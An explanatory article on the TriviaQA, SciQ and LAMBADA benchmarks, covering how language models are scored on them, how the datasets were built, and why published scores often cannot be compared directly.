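# TriviaQA, SciQ and LAMBADA: what the tests measure in language models and how far the scores carry over

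## What the three tests are and how a language model is scored

TriviaQA, SciQ and LAMBADA are English-language benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking rule that researchers use to compare language models. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions, and LAMBADA contains passages from novels with the last word removed. LAMBADA appeared in 2016 and the other two in 2017, when question-answering systems were usually small neural networks trained for one kind of test. Researchers now run the same items on general language models, often in a form that the designers did not plan for, so two scores published under the same benchmark name may come from rather different tasks.

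A typical question in *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War. The model must write its own short answer, here *The Guns of Navarone*. In the original design, it also receives documents that contain the answer.

*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) includes the SciQ question "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" The model must choose between alpha, beta, gamma and zeta decay. Alpha decay is correct. The other three are distractors, wrong options meant to look plausible, although zeta decay does not exist. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

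Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one passage, musicians start playing a jig, dancers fill a courtyard, and the narrator's feet begin to tap. The last sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved dancing", and the model must predict the word "dancing". Someone who saw only the rest of that sentence could just as easily guess "reading" or "music".

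### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text: a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer stretch follows by multiplication, as Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, set out:

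p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose a model splits "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", and gives "danc" a probability of 0.3 after the passage above and "ing" a probability of 0.9 once "danc" is added. The whole word then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

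There are two ways to get an answer from these numbers. One is to have the model generate text. The software picks a next token, appends it to the text, runs the model again and repeats until a stopping rule applies. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several partial answers and chooses the best at the end. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept four in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Both methods produce free text, which somebody still has to mark.

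The other way is option scoring, in which the model writes nothing. The tester appends each option to the question separately and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the probability per token on most of their multiple-choice tests. On a few, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which offsets the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question.

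SciQ can be scored by either method. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) printed the options in the prompt, let the model write at most eight tokens, and marked a reply correct only if it began with the correct label. The model under study scored 51.00% this way before the training that the paper investigates. Such a score depends on both knowledge of science and the ability to reply in the required form, because a model that doesn't give a label gets no credit. Option scoring always produces a choice, even for a model that would never have written a label.

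LAMBADA has no answer options, but each item has exactly one accepted word, so the software can check whether the model's most probable tokens spell it. *Voltic* (2026), which runs LAMBADA through the software library Language Model Evaluation Harness, counts an item as correct only if the model predicts all the tokens of the final word. If that word were "dancing", for example, "danc" followed by "ers" would fail.

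### Prompts and marking rules

Many of the models tested are base models, which are trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. A base model may continue a bare question with more questions. The tester therefore writes a prompt that an answer would naturally continue, such as the question on one line and "Answer:" on the next. With a model trained to follow instructions, the tester can simply ask for the answer and nothing else.

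A few-shot prompt includes several solved examples before the real question, a one-shot prompt includes one, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. The examples become part of the model's input but do not change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into their model's limit of 2,048 tokens. Much of the benefit comes from making the form of the answer clear, but examples do not always help. On LAMBADA, their largest model scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, though the layout of the prompt also changed with the number of examples.

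Older papers use "zero-shot" more loosely. Radford and colleagues applied it to any use of a model without training on the task, and their prompt for trivia-like questions included example questions with answers. Anyone comparing scores across papers needs to check the prompt as well as the label.

A test is open-book if the prompt includes a document or passage to answer from, and closed-book if the model has only what it learned in training. The same TriviaQA question can be asked either way. An open-book score reflects reading at least in part, while a closed-book score reflects what the model remembers.

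All three tests are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, but what counts as right differs between them. On SciQ, the model must choose the correct option. The standard rule for TriviaQA is exact match, which means the model's answer must be identical to a listed answer after light clean-up, such as ignoring capital letters. Joshi and colleagues expanded the list with aliases, or other names for the same thing, taken from Wikipedia. About 93% of the answers in a sample of 200 were titles of Wikipedia articles, so this covers most of the test. They also reported F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "Napoleonic" gets some credit when the listed answer is "Napoleonic Wars".

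Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the correct text, and lower is better. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each unit of the correct text, averaging these values, and raising *e* to the average. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. On LAMBADA, the calculation includes only the final word of each passage.

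Perplexity is useful when models barely differ in accuracy. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tried in 2016 got more than 0.1% of the last words right, but their perplexities ranged from 768 to 16,318. The model with the lowest perplexity gave the right word far more probability than the model with the highest.

Benchmarks usually have a training set for fitting a system, a development (or validation) set for making choices about it, and a test set for the final score. Joshi and colleagues put 80% of TriviaQA's questions in the training set and 10% in each of the other two. SciQ has 11,679 training questions and 1,000 in each of the other sets. LAMBADA has 4,869 development passages and 5,153 test passages, and its training set is the raw text of 2,662 other novels.

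It is easy to overlook which portion of a dataset a score comes from. Brown and colleagues report TriviaQA scores of 64.3% zero-shot and 68.0% one-shot on the development set, and 71.2% few-shot on the test set. Part of the rise from one-shot to few-shot may therefore come from the different questions rather than the added examples.

### From trained readers to general models

The first systems tested on TriviaQA and SciQ were trained on each test's own training set. On TriviaQA, the best reader Joshi and colleagues trained, a neural network that marks the start and end of an answer in a document, reached about 40% exact match on Wikipedia documents, compared with 79.7% for a person. On SciQ, Welbl and colleagues' best neural reader scored 74.1% and a plain text-search method scored 80.0%, while people with access to the web scored 87.8%. These scores measured how well a design could learn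 one task from examples.

Unlike the other two tests, LAMBADA was meant from the start for general language models trained on ordinary text. Paperno and colleagues asked others not to build systems that could only complete passages of this kind. For some years, no general model did well on it.

This changed in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Radford and colleagues trained it on about eight million web documents, without targeting any particular task. They reasoned that ordinary web text already contains demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French phrase beside its English translation, and that a model that becomes good enough at predicting such text will learn the tasks too. The LAMBADA results supported this reasoning. GPT-2 lowered the best known perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 and, with a filter on unlikely final words, got 63.24% of the words right.

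GPT-2 did poorly on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a collection broadly similar to TriviaQA, its answers exactly matched the accepted ones for 4.1% of the questions. Systems that first searched for a relevant document scored 30 to 50%.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. It raised the few-shot result on Natural Questions to 29.9%. On TriviaQA it scored 71.2% closed-book, above both the 60.5% of the best closed-book system trained on the task and the 68.0% that Brown and colleagues list for a system that was trained on the task and also searched a store of 21 million documents. After that there was little reason to train a separate system just to obtain a score, and the training sets became a source of solved examples for prompts. Brown and colleagues used them this way, though for LAMBADA they took the examples from the development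 set.

### Who runs the tests now

In 2026 the main users are researchers who train base models and want to test whether a change in method has helped. SciQ and LAMBADA suit them because a small model scores well above chance early in its training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tracked a 3-billion-parameter model between 21 billion and 100 billion tokens of training on web text. LAMBADA accuracy rose at every checkpoint, from 39.0% to 48.7%. SciQ accuracy rose from 67.8% to 77.2% by 63 billion tokens, then fell to 76.2%. The fall may be due to chance, since the selection of questions alone gives a score of this size a standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test.

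The same caution applies to comparisons between training methods. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training one design of about a billion parameters: on a central cluster, with an existing method for scattered machines, and with a new method in which each machine trains only part of the model. The SciQ scores were 77.5%, 76.9% and 76.5%, respectively. The highest and lowest scores differ by ten questions, which is too few to rank the methods, and the new method came out ahead on the average of eight tests. The SciQ scores do support the conclusion that the new method caused no large drop in accuracy.

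*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example for LAMBADA. It tests whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences helps a model learn from web text afterwards. In a model with a billion parameters, the warm-up lowered LAMBADA perplexity from 113.7 to 76.5, averaged over three training runs, and the runs differed by far less than that. At 160 million parameters, perplexity fell from 404.8 to 337.6, but the runs varied by about 40 points either way. Guo and colleagues treat LAMBADA as supporting evidence and base their conclusion mainly on how well the models predict held-out web text.

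TriviaQA also serves as a quick check of how well a model recalls facts. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) used 500 TriviaQA questions to compare original models with versions that had parts of other models grafted into them.

A second group of users studies hallucination, which is when a model confidently states something false. They need questions with short, known answers so that software can label each reply true or false. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) takes its questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and a conversational test, and drops SciQ items with answers longer than five words.

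Developers of the strongest models tend to emphasize other abilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, introduces V4-Pro by its knowledge, coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps), without mentioning any of the three tests in that summary. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which dates the release to April 24, 2026, describes its positioning as "agentic and coding-first". The place to look for a TriviaQA score in such a release is the results for the base version, if the developer provides them. Outside researchers still use the test on leading models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three smaller models.

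The table gives each test as its designers specified it.

| Test | Year | Source of the text | Test items | Form of the answer | Marking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | Questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites; documents from Wikipedia and the web | 7,701 questions with Wikipedia documents; 9,509 with web documents | Short free text | Exact match with aliases; F1 |
| SciQ | 2017 | Questions by crowd workers, based on science textbooks | 1,000 (884 in a version without options) | One of four options | Accuracy |
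| LAMBADA | 2016 | Unpublished novels | 5,153 | Last word of a passage | Accuracy on the exact word; perplexity |

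## Running TriviaQA with its documents

Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA from questions that trivia enthusiasts had already written for other people, then looked for documents that might contain the evidence. In some earlier reading tests, crowd workers wrote questions about a passage in front of them, which can shape what they ask and how they word it. TriviaQA's questions are natural, but nobody wrote or chose a document to fit any of them.

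### From quiz websites to a reading test

Joshi and colleagues took questions from the 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped those with fewer than four tokens, which were mostly too simple or too vague. They then collected documents in two ways.

For the web documents, TriviaQA's creators searched Bing for each question without its answer, to avoid biasing the results. From the top 50 links, they removed the trivia sites they had used as sources and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. They then downloaded the top ten remaining pages and discarded PDFs and badly formatted files. For the Wikipedia documents, they used TAGME, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, and added the articles it found for each question.

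Finally, Joshi and colleagues deleted every document that did not contain the answer string. That left 95,956 questions and 662,659 documents, which average 2,895 words. They also released an unfiltered version with 110,495 questions and about 740,000 documents, which suits tests in which a model answers from memory or searches for evidence. The extra 14,539 questions had no document left after the filter, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

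Scores on the web and Wikipedia portions also need to be reported separately, because the original rules count questions differently. On Wikipedia, each question counts once, with all its documents (1.8 on average) taken together. On the web portion, each question-document pair counts separately, so a question with seven documents counts seven times. The web test set has 9,509 questions and 65,059 documents.

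Joshi and colleagues assumed that a document answers its question if the answer string appears in it, an assumption called distant supervision. Nobody checked that each document does. They show how the assumption can fail using the question about the 1961 commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign. One passage introduces *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson. It contains the title, so it meets the condition, but it doesn't connect the film to the campaign. A model given only this passage has to guess or rely on what it learned in training. A useful document explains that the failed campaign, and the Battle of Leros in particular, inspired a 1957 novel and then the film.

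### What the questions required in 2017

Joshi and colleagues classified by hand 100 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 100 with web evidence to find out what kind of reading the test involves. A question could fall into several categories.

| What the reader has to do | Wikipedia | Web | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a sentence built differently from the question | 69% | 65% | The question asks in which country the Battle of El Alamein took place; the text mentions "the 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt" |
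| Recognize synonyms | 41% | 39% | The question asks what people commonly call solid CO2; the text has "frozen solid form" and "dry ice" |
| Combine several sentences | 40% | 35% | One sentence has Perseus asking for a god's aid; the next has Athena and Hermes helping "him" to kill Medusa |
| Add knowledge of the world | 17% | 17% | The question asks for the female member of Eurythmics; the text names Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart |
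| Find the answer in a list or table | none reported | 7% | The question asks which mineral is number 2 on Mohs' scale of hardness |

With samples of 100, each of the larger percentages could easily be off by five points or more. Even so, questions that needed several sentences to answer were over three times as common in TriviaQA as in SQuAD, a 2016 test built on short Wikipedia passages. The Eurythmics example also shows that some questions can't be answered from the document alone, since the reader has to know that Annie is usually a woman's name.

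Systems of the time scored low on this task. On the Wikipedia test set, picking a random Wikipedia entity linked to the documents gave 12.7% exact match, and a classifier that ranked candidate answers by hand-designed features reached about 23%. BiDAF, a neural reader, scored 40%, compared with 68% on SQuAD. It correctly answered 50% of the TriviaQA questions with five words or fewer, but only 32% of those with 20 or more.

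Document length was part of the difficulty. BiDAF could not handle whole documents, so Joshi and colleagues gave it the first 800 words of each. The shortened documents contained the answer string for only 82.8% of the test questions, so BiDAF could not score higher than that. Modern models can take in far longer texts, but a tester who shortens the documents to save money again limits the score to the share of questions whose answers remain in the text.

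### What the human figure measures

Joshi and colleagues report human performance of 79.7% on Wikipedia documents. This figure comes from one annotator, who worked through 986 questions with Wikipedia documents and 1,345 with web documents. The annotator was to answer only if the document contained the minimum facts needed to identify the answer. For example, one question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A document that names Brigham Young as the city's founder is enough to answer it.

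An abstention counts against the human score just as a wrong answer does, so the score mostly measures how often the documents contain the needed facts, not how often people misread them. Joshi and colleagues give the same two numbers, 79.7% for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the web, as the share of questions that the evidence answers. A language model can exceed the human score by filling gaps in a document from memory, so a model that scores 85% has not necessarily read better than a person.

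Joshi and colleagues also examined 100 of BiDAF's wrong answers on the Wikipedia development set. In 19 cases none of the documents contained the evidence, in three the answer key was wrong, and in three BiDAF gave a valid answer that the key did not list. Another 12 answers were partly correct. BiDAF got about 60% of the questions wrong, so the 25 cases with missing evidence or a wrong or incomplete key correspond to roughly 15% of the whole set.

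The remaining mistakes are more informative about reading. Paraphrase played a part in 29 of the 100 errors, and the need to combine sentences in 18. In 15, the answer came after the 800-word cutoff. In 11, similar names misled the model. For example, one question is in which series Rebecca Front plays a certain detective, and the document lists all her roles.

The questions that the annotator answered correctly form a verified subset, with 881 questions on Wikipedia documents and 1,094 pairs of a question and a web document. (881 is 89% of 986, which does not quite match the human figure, and Joshi and colleagues do not explain the difference.) BiDAF did better on this cleaner material, scoring 44.9% instead of 40.3% on Wikipedia and 49.5% instead of 40.7% on the web. The verified subset is the better choice for testing reading, but it is small. Its Wikipedia test portion has 584 questions,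 so a score near 45% has a standard error of about two points.

### When the model already knows the answer

BiDAF had to take every answer from the document, but a language model writes its own answer and can do so without using the document. Since GPT-3 answered most TriviaQA questions closed-book, much of a modern model's score with documents could come from memory.

Standard contamination checks, which search a model's training data for copies of the test questions, do not settle this. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which studies the same problem in tests of AI search agents, points out that broad training can cover the facts a benchmark asks about even if the benchmark never leaked. Such coverage is almost unavoidable for TriviaQA, since its facts are the kind that appear on Wikipedia and many other websites.

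One way around the problem is to use documents about invented people, places and events. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had a data company hire people to write 17,954 of them, each about 1,000 words long. In one, a ransomware attack hits the fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions per document from an automatic summary, and a third group answered them from the full text. Because the question writers saw only the summary, about 20% of the questions have no answer in the document, and the correct reply to those is "unanswerable".

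Monteiro and colleagues tested models on RepLiQA and on the Wikipedia portion of TriviaQA. They ran some models both with and without the documents. The table shows recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's reply.

| Model | TriviaQA with document | TriviaQA without | RepLiQA with document | RepLiQA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
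| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |

On TriviaQA, removing the document made little difference to most of the models, and three of the six did better without it. GPT-4o gained six points. Its exact-match score without documents was 86.4%, above the "human" score of 79.7%. Monteiro and colleagues think the documents probably distracted the models. Many TriviaQA documents also lack the necessary facts, which may add to the effect, because a model that sticks closely to such a document will answer incorrectly. On RepLiQA, by contrast, GPT-4o's recall fell from 60.9% to 8.6% without the document.

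Memory may not explain all of the 26-point gap between GPT-4o's scores on TriviaQA and RepLiQA with documents, because the tests differ in other ways. RepLiQA's reference answers are often whole sentences, and reproducing every word of a sentence is harder than reproducing a name. The RepLiQA scores without documents also leave out the unanswerable questions, while the scores with documents appear to include them. Comparing scores on the same test with and without the document is safer because the form of the answers affects that comparison less, and it still shows a very large difference between TriviaQA and RepLiQA.

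Recall has its own weakness, because long replies can match words in the reference answer by chance. This partly explains how GPT-3.5 scored 34.7% on RepLiQA without documents. When asked what a fictional Dr. Moreno had noted about lack of sleep, it wrote a long paragraph that mentioned depression and anxiety, both of which were in the reference answer. A no-document score on invented material therefore gives a nonzero baseline for lucky guesses.

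The results also suggest that a larger model can recall many more facts without being much better at reading. Llama 3 70B beat the 8B version by 25 points on TriviaQA without documents, but by less than two on RepLiQA with documents. Size does sometimes help with reading, though, as Mistral Large beat Mistral Small by about eight points on RepLiQA.

Monteiro and colleagues released RepLiQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025, so that testers could use a part that no existing model had seen. All five are now public, and a newer model may have learned the invented facts in training. Anyone who uses RepLiQA today should first run it without documents, because a score well above those in the table would suggest that the model had already learned those facts. Some of the writers also seem to have used chatbots against their instructions. For example, 25 documents end with a note that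 the conclusion was left out at the user's request.

### Changing the fact in the document

Testers can also alter TriviaQA's documents to separate reading from remembering. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked 6,557 questions from TriviaQA's validation set, each with no document, with the original document (summarized if longer than 500 tokens), with a version in which a language model had replaced the answer with a wrong one, and with an unrelated document. GPT-4o judged the replies against the listed answers. In every column of the table, a reply counts as correct only if it gives the true answer.

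| Model | No document | Right document | Answer changed | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 31.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 33.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

These models clearly use the documents. The right document raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 38 points, which memory cannot explain. The documents also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 31 points to nine.

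The raw score with documents still favors models that know more. A fairer measure of reading is the share of previously missed questions that the document fixes:

(accuracy with the document − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For Gemma 2 9B this is (0.906 − 0.749) ÷ 0.251, or about 63%. For Qwen 2.5 3B it is 67%, so the model with the lowest score made slightly better use of the documents than the model with the highest. All six models fall between 59% and 67%, so they differ much less in reading than their closed-book scores suggest. The calculation assumes that the document never makes a model miss a question it would otherwise get right. This is not quite true, but the result is still more informative than the raw score.

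The altered documents show what happens when the text and the model's memory disagree. A model that relied only on the text would almost never give the true answer, which has been removed, while one that relied only on memory would score the same as with no document. The models scored between these extremes, at 30% to 41%, or roughly half to 70% of each model's closed-book accuracy. Clues left behind by the editing may explain some of the correct answers.

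A model that keeps the true answer may have read the document correctly and noticed that it is wrong, which is useful in many settings. The prompt therefore needs to specify whether the model should answer according to the document or the facts. Without that instruction, the test measures both reading ability and which source the model relies on.

Liu and colleagues also define a measure that does not depend on whether the final answer is right. They call it contextual log-likelihood gain:

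gain = log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question)

If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 gives only 0.12. If the document misleads the model, the gain is negative. This measure detects an effect even on questions the model answers correctly both with and without the document, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

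Researchers were swapping answers in documents before today's chat models existed. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) found that trained question-answering systems gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA, a test based on news articles. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which included TriviaQA in its experiments, replaced the answer in all the evidence and found that the model still gave the memorized answer 2% to 15% of the time. When only some of the documents were changed, the model tended to give the original answer. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who tested different models and changed the documents differently.

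The choice of replacement matters too. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a survey of such tests, calls swapping names the most popular approach but notes that it can spoil the grammar of a passage. Swapping can also produce nonsense, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" as the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Surprisingly, *Rich Knowledge Sources* found that the model gave the original answer more often when the replacement was more sensible. A tester should therefore try more than one kind of replacement before drawing conclusions about a model.

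Memory may affect reading even when it agrees with the document. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) tested a system based on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, on a benchmark derived from TriviaQA. The system's F1 score, based on exact matches, was 60.6 with TriviaQA's own document in the prompt and 68.3 with a relevant document from Pythia's training data. The paper concludes that models make better use of text they have seen before. Another possible reason is that TriviaQA's documents are often poor evidence. Separating these explanations would require an experiment with new and familiar documents of equal quality.

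### TriviaQA in long-context test suites

TriviaQA has been reused in suites that test how well models handle very long inputs. The tasks called TriviaQA in these suites are quite different from one another, and some involve little searching through long text.

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 TriviaQA questions with an average input of 8,209 words. Most of that length comes from 2 to 24 solved examples, each with its own passage. The test question and its passage come at the end, so a model can ignore nearly everything before them and still answer. When an input is too long for a model, the software cuts out the middle, which removes examples but usually keeps the passage needed to answer the question.

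The scores fit this description. Llama 2 7B, which can take in only about 4,000 tokens, scored 81.9 on TriviaQA inputs of up to 4,000 words and 83.4 on those above 8,000. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, its score fell from 36.8 to 24.4 over the same range. GPT-3.5's TriviaQA score also hardly changed (88.1 and 87.4), while its HotpotQA score dropped from 64.6 to 50.9. A high TriviaQA score in LongBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a long input.

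Models may also answer from memory instead of using the documents. Bai and colleagues reran their single-document and multi-document tests without the documents, and recommended using the difference between the two scores as an indicator of real understanding. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B scored 25.4 with the documents and 25.5 without them. They did not run this check on TriviaQA, which they class as a few-shot task. On the successor, *LongBench v2* (2024), most models scored 25% to 30% without the documents, close to random guessing, so memory explains much less of the scores there.

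In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) test whether a model can find the answer to a TriviaQA question in a long input. They place a short passage containing the answer among other Wikipedia passages that a search system retrieved for the same question. The other passages don't contain the answer, but they cover related subjects, so they are harder to dismiss than random text. The researchers put the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions in turn and vary the length of the whole input from about 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. A reply counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it.

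Yen and colleagues averaged scores on TriviaQA and three other question-answering tests. From the shortest to the longest input, GPT-4o's average fell only from 73.9 to 70.2, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74.0 to 56.2 and Mistral Nemo's from 67.8 to 40.0. They also found that scores on these retrieval tasks predict results on other realistic long-input tasks better than the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model looks for a planted sentence in unrelated essays. They recommend the retrieval tasks for quick checks during development, partly because they also work with base models.

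TriviaQA probably makes the decline look smaller than it is. Of the four tests, Yen and colleagues filtered only PopQA to limit the effect of memory, by keeping questions about obscure subjects. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model finds the right passage for a share *f* of the questions and otherwise answers from memory with accuracy *k*. Its score is then

score = f + (1 − f) × k

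Suppose the chance of finding the passage, *f*, drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in a longer input. A model that can answer 75% of the questions from memory (*k* = 0.75) falls from 97.5% to 87.5%, while a model with *k* = 0.1 falls from 91% to 55%. The same decline in finding the passage lowers the first model's score by 10 points and the second's by 36. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the surrounding passages can also mislead them. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) also reports that when a document contradicts what a model knows, the model relies more on its memory as the input gets longer.

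HELMET is still in use. *WavePrune* (2026), which studies a change to how models track word positions, ran six of HELMET's seven categories, including the one with TriviaQA. A before-and-after comparison like this is safer than a ranking of different models. If the change doesn't affect the model's knowledge, *k* stays about the same and a drop in the score suggests worse use of the input. But by the calculation above, the score falls by only (1 − *k*) times the drop in *f*. For a model that knows three quarters of the answers, a four-point fall on TriviaQA could mean that it now misses the passage in another 16% of the questions.

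## Running TriviaQA from memory and marking the answers

Researchers usually run TriviaQA on language models closed-book, with a few-shot prompt and a short written answer. In an early comparison, *Entities as Experts* (2020) tested four trained systems on the unfiltered development questions. The two that answered from memory scored 42.3% and 43.2%, slightly below the weaker of the two that used documents (45.1% and 55.4%).

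*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on its first Llama base models, includes a typical prompt. The prompt opens with "Answer these questions:" and a solved question about what a bothy is in Scotland, with the answer "House". The next question is which modern country the ancient city of Troy lies in, and the prompt ends with "A:".

### Which questions the score covers

TriviaQA comes in several versions, and a reported score may refer to any of them. The table gives the sizes of the validation (development) sets in the copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

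| Version | Entries | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 11,313 | All questions, including those with no document that contains the answer |
| Filtered, web | 9,951 | Questions with the answer in a web document |
| Filtered, Wikipedia | 7,993 | Questions with the answer in a Wikipedia document |
| Filtered, both | 17,944 | The web and Wikipedia lists joined together |

In the joined version, a question with both kinds of document appears twice. At least 6,631 of the 17,944 entries must be repeats, because the unfiltered set, which includes the filtered questions, has only 11,313 questions. Without the documents, the two entries are identical and the question counts double. Anyone who treats all the entries as separate questions will also underestimate the margin of error.

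Repeated questions can cause more trouble when a tester splits the data. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) divides the 17,944 entries into 8,000 for testing and 9,944 for choosing settings. If the split was random and included the repeats, about half of the repeated questions are in both sets.

The filtered questions are probably easier to answer from memory, since an answer found in a collected document is likely to be reasonably well documented. The filter removed about 13% of the questions. If a model answered 75% of the filtered questions and 50% of the removed ones correctly, it would score 0.87 × 75 + 0.13 × 50, or about 72%, on the unfiltered set. The Wikipedia subset is even narrower, since the answer has to appear in a Wikipedia document.

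According to *LLaMA*, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were tested on the unfiltered test set, but the online server that marked it no longer runs. Meta therefore used the filtered development set, so LLaMA's scores and GPT-3's few-shot score come from different questions.

### Llama 2 against DeepSeek-V3

In November 2026, LLM Reference, a website that collects published benchmark scores, listed Llama 2 34B first on TriviaQA with 84.5 and DeepSeek-V3 second with 82.9. Llama 2 34B is a 2023 model that Meta never released, while DeepSeek-V3 is newer and far larger.

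Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), confirms the 84.5 for Llama 2 34B as an exact-match score with five solved examples, on the Wikipedia subset of the filtered development set. The 82.9 comes from DeepSeek's page for its model, in a row that specifies five examples and exact match but not which questions were used. If DeepSeek used the unfiltered set, or the web and Wikipedia questions together, its model was probably tested on harder questions. The 1.6-point lead is therefore no evidence that Llama 2 34B recalls more facts. The leaderboard also omits Llama 2 70B, which scored 87.6 under the same conditions as the 34B model.

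Scores from one developer's run are safer to compare. DeepSeek's row also lists 80.0, 71.9 and 82.7 for three other models, which are comparable with the 82.9 if DeepSeek tested all four in the same way.

Developers disagree about whether Llama 2 was given documents when it was tested on TriviaQA. *Mistral 7B* (2023), a report on a competing model, lists as a difference from the Llama 2 paper that it does not provide Wikipedia documents on TriviaQA, which implies that Meta did. But *Llama 2* presents the test as one of world knowledge and mentions no documents. It also reports scores with 64 solved examples, and 64 examples with full documents could not have fitted into the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. Most likely, then, "Wiki" in Meta's results refers to the choice of questions, and the scores are closed-book.

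Two tests of the same models can rank them differently. In Meta's zero-shot results, Llama 2 13B scored 73.1% and the 7B version 65.8%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the 7B model scored two points higher than the 13B when neither was given a document. The two teams used different questions and marking methods, and possibly different versions of the models.

For these reasons, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, advise against copying scores from other papers unless the same code produced them. They maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness and have often failed to reproduce published results. They warn that the prompt printed in a paper is not enough to reproduce a result, because authors often tidy it up for readers. They recommend publishing the code and the model's raw answers as well. With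 the raw answers, anyone can mark the test again under a different rule without rerunning the model.

### How many solved examples

*Llama 2* reports results for several base models with different numbers of examples, all on the Wikipedia subset and all by exact match.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 5 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 55.7% | 59.6% | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.6% | 61.1% |
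| Llama 1 7B | 63.3% | 67.4% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.8% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 34B | 81.0% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.4% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 87.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five examples, which are probably enough to show the form of the answer. Going from 5 to 64 examples adds little, and Falcon 7B gets worse.

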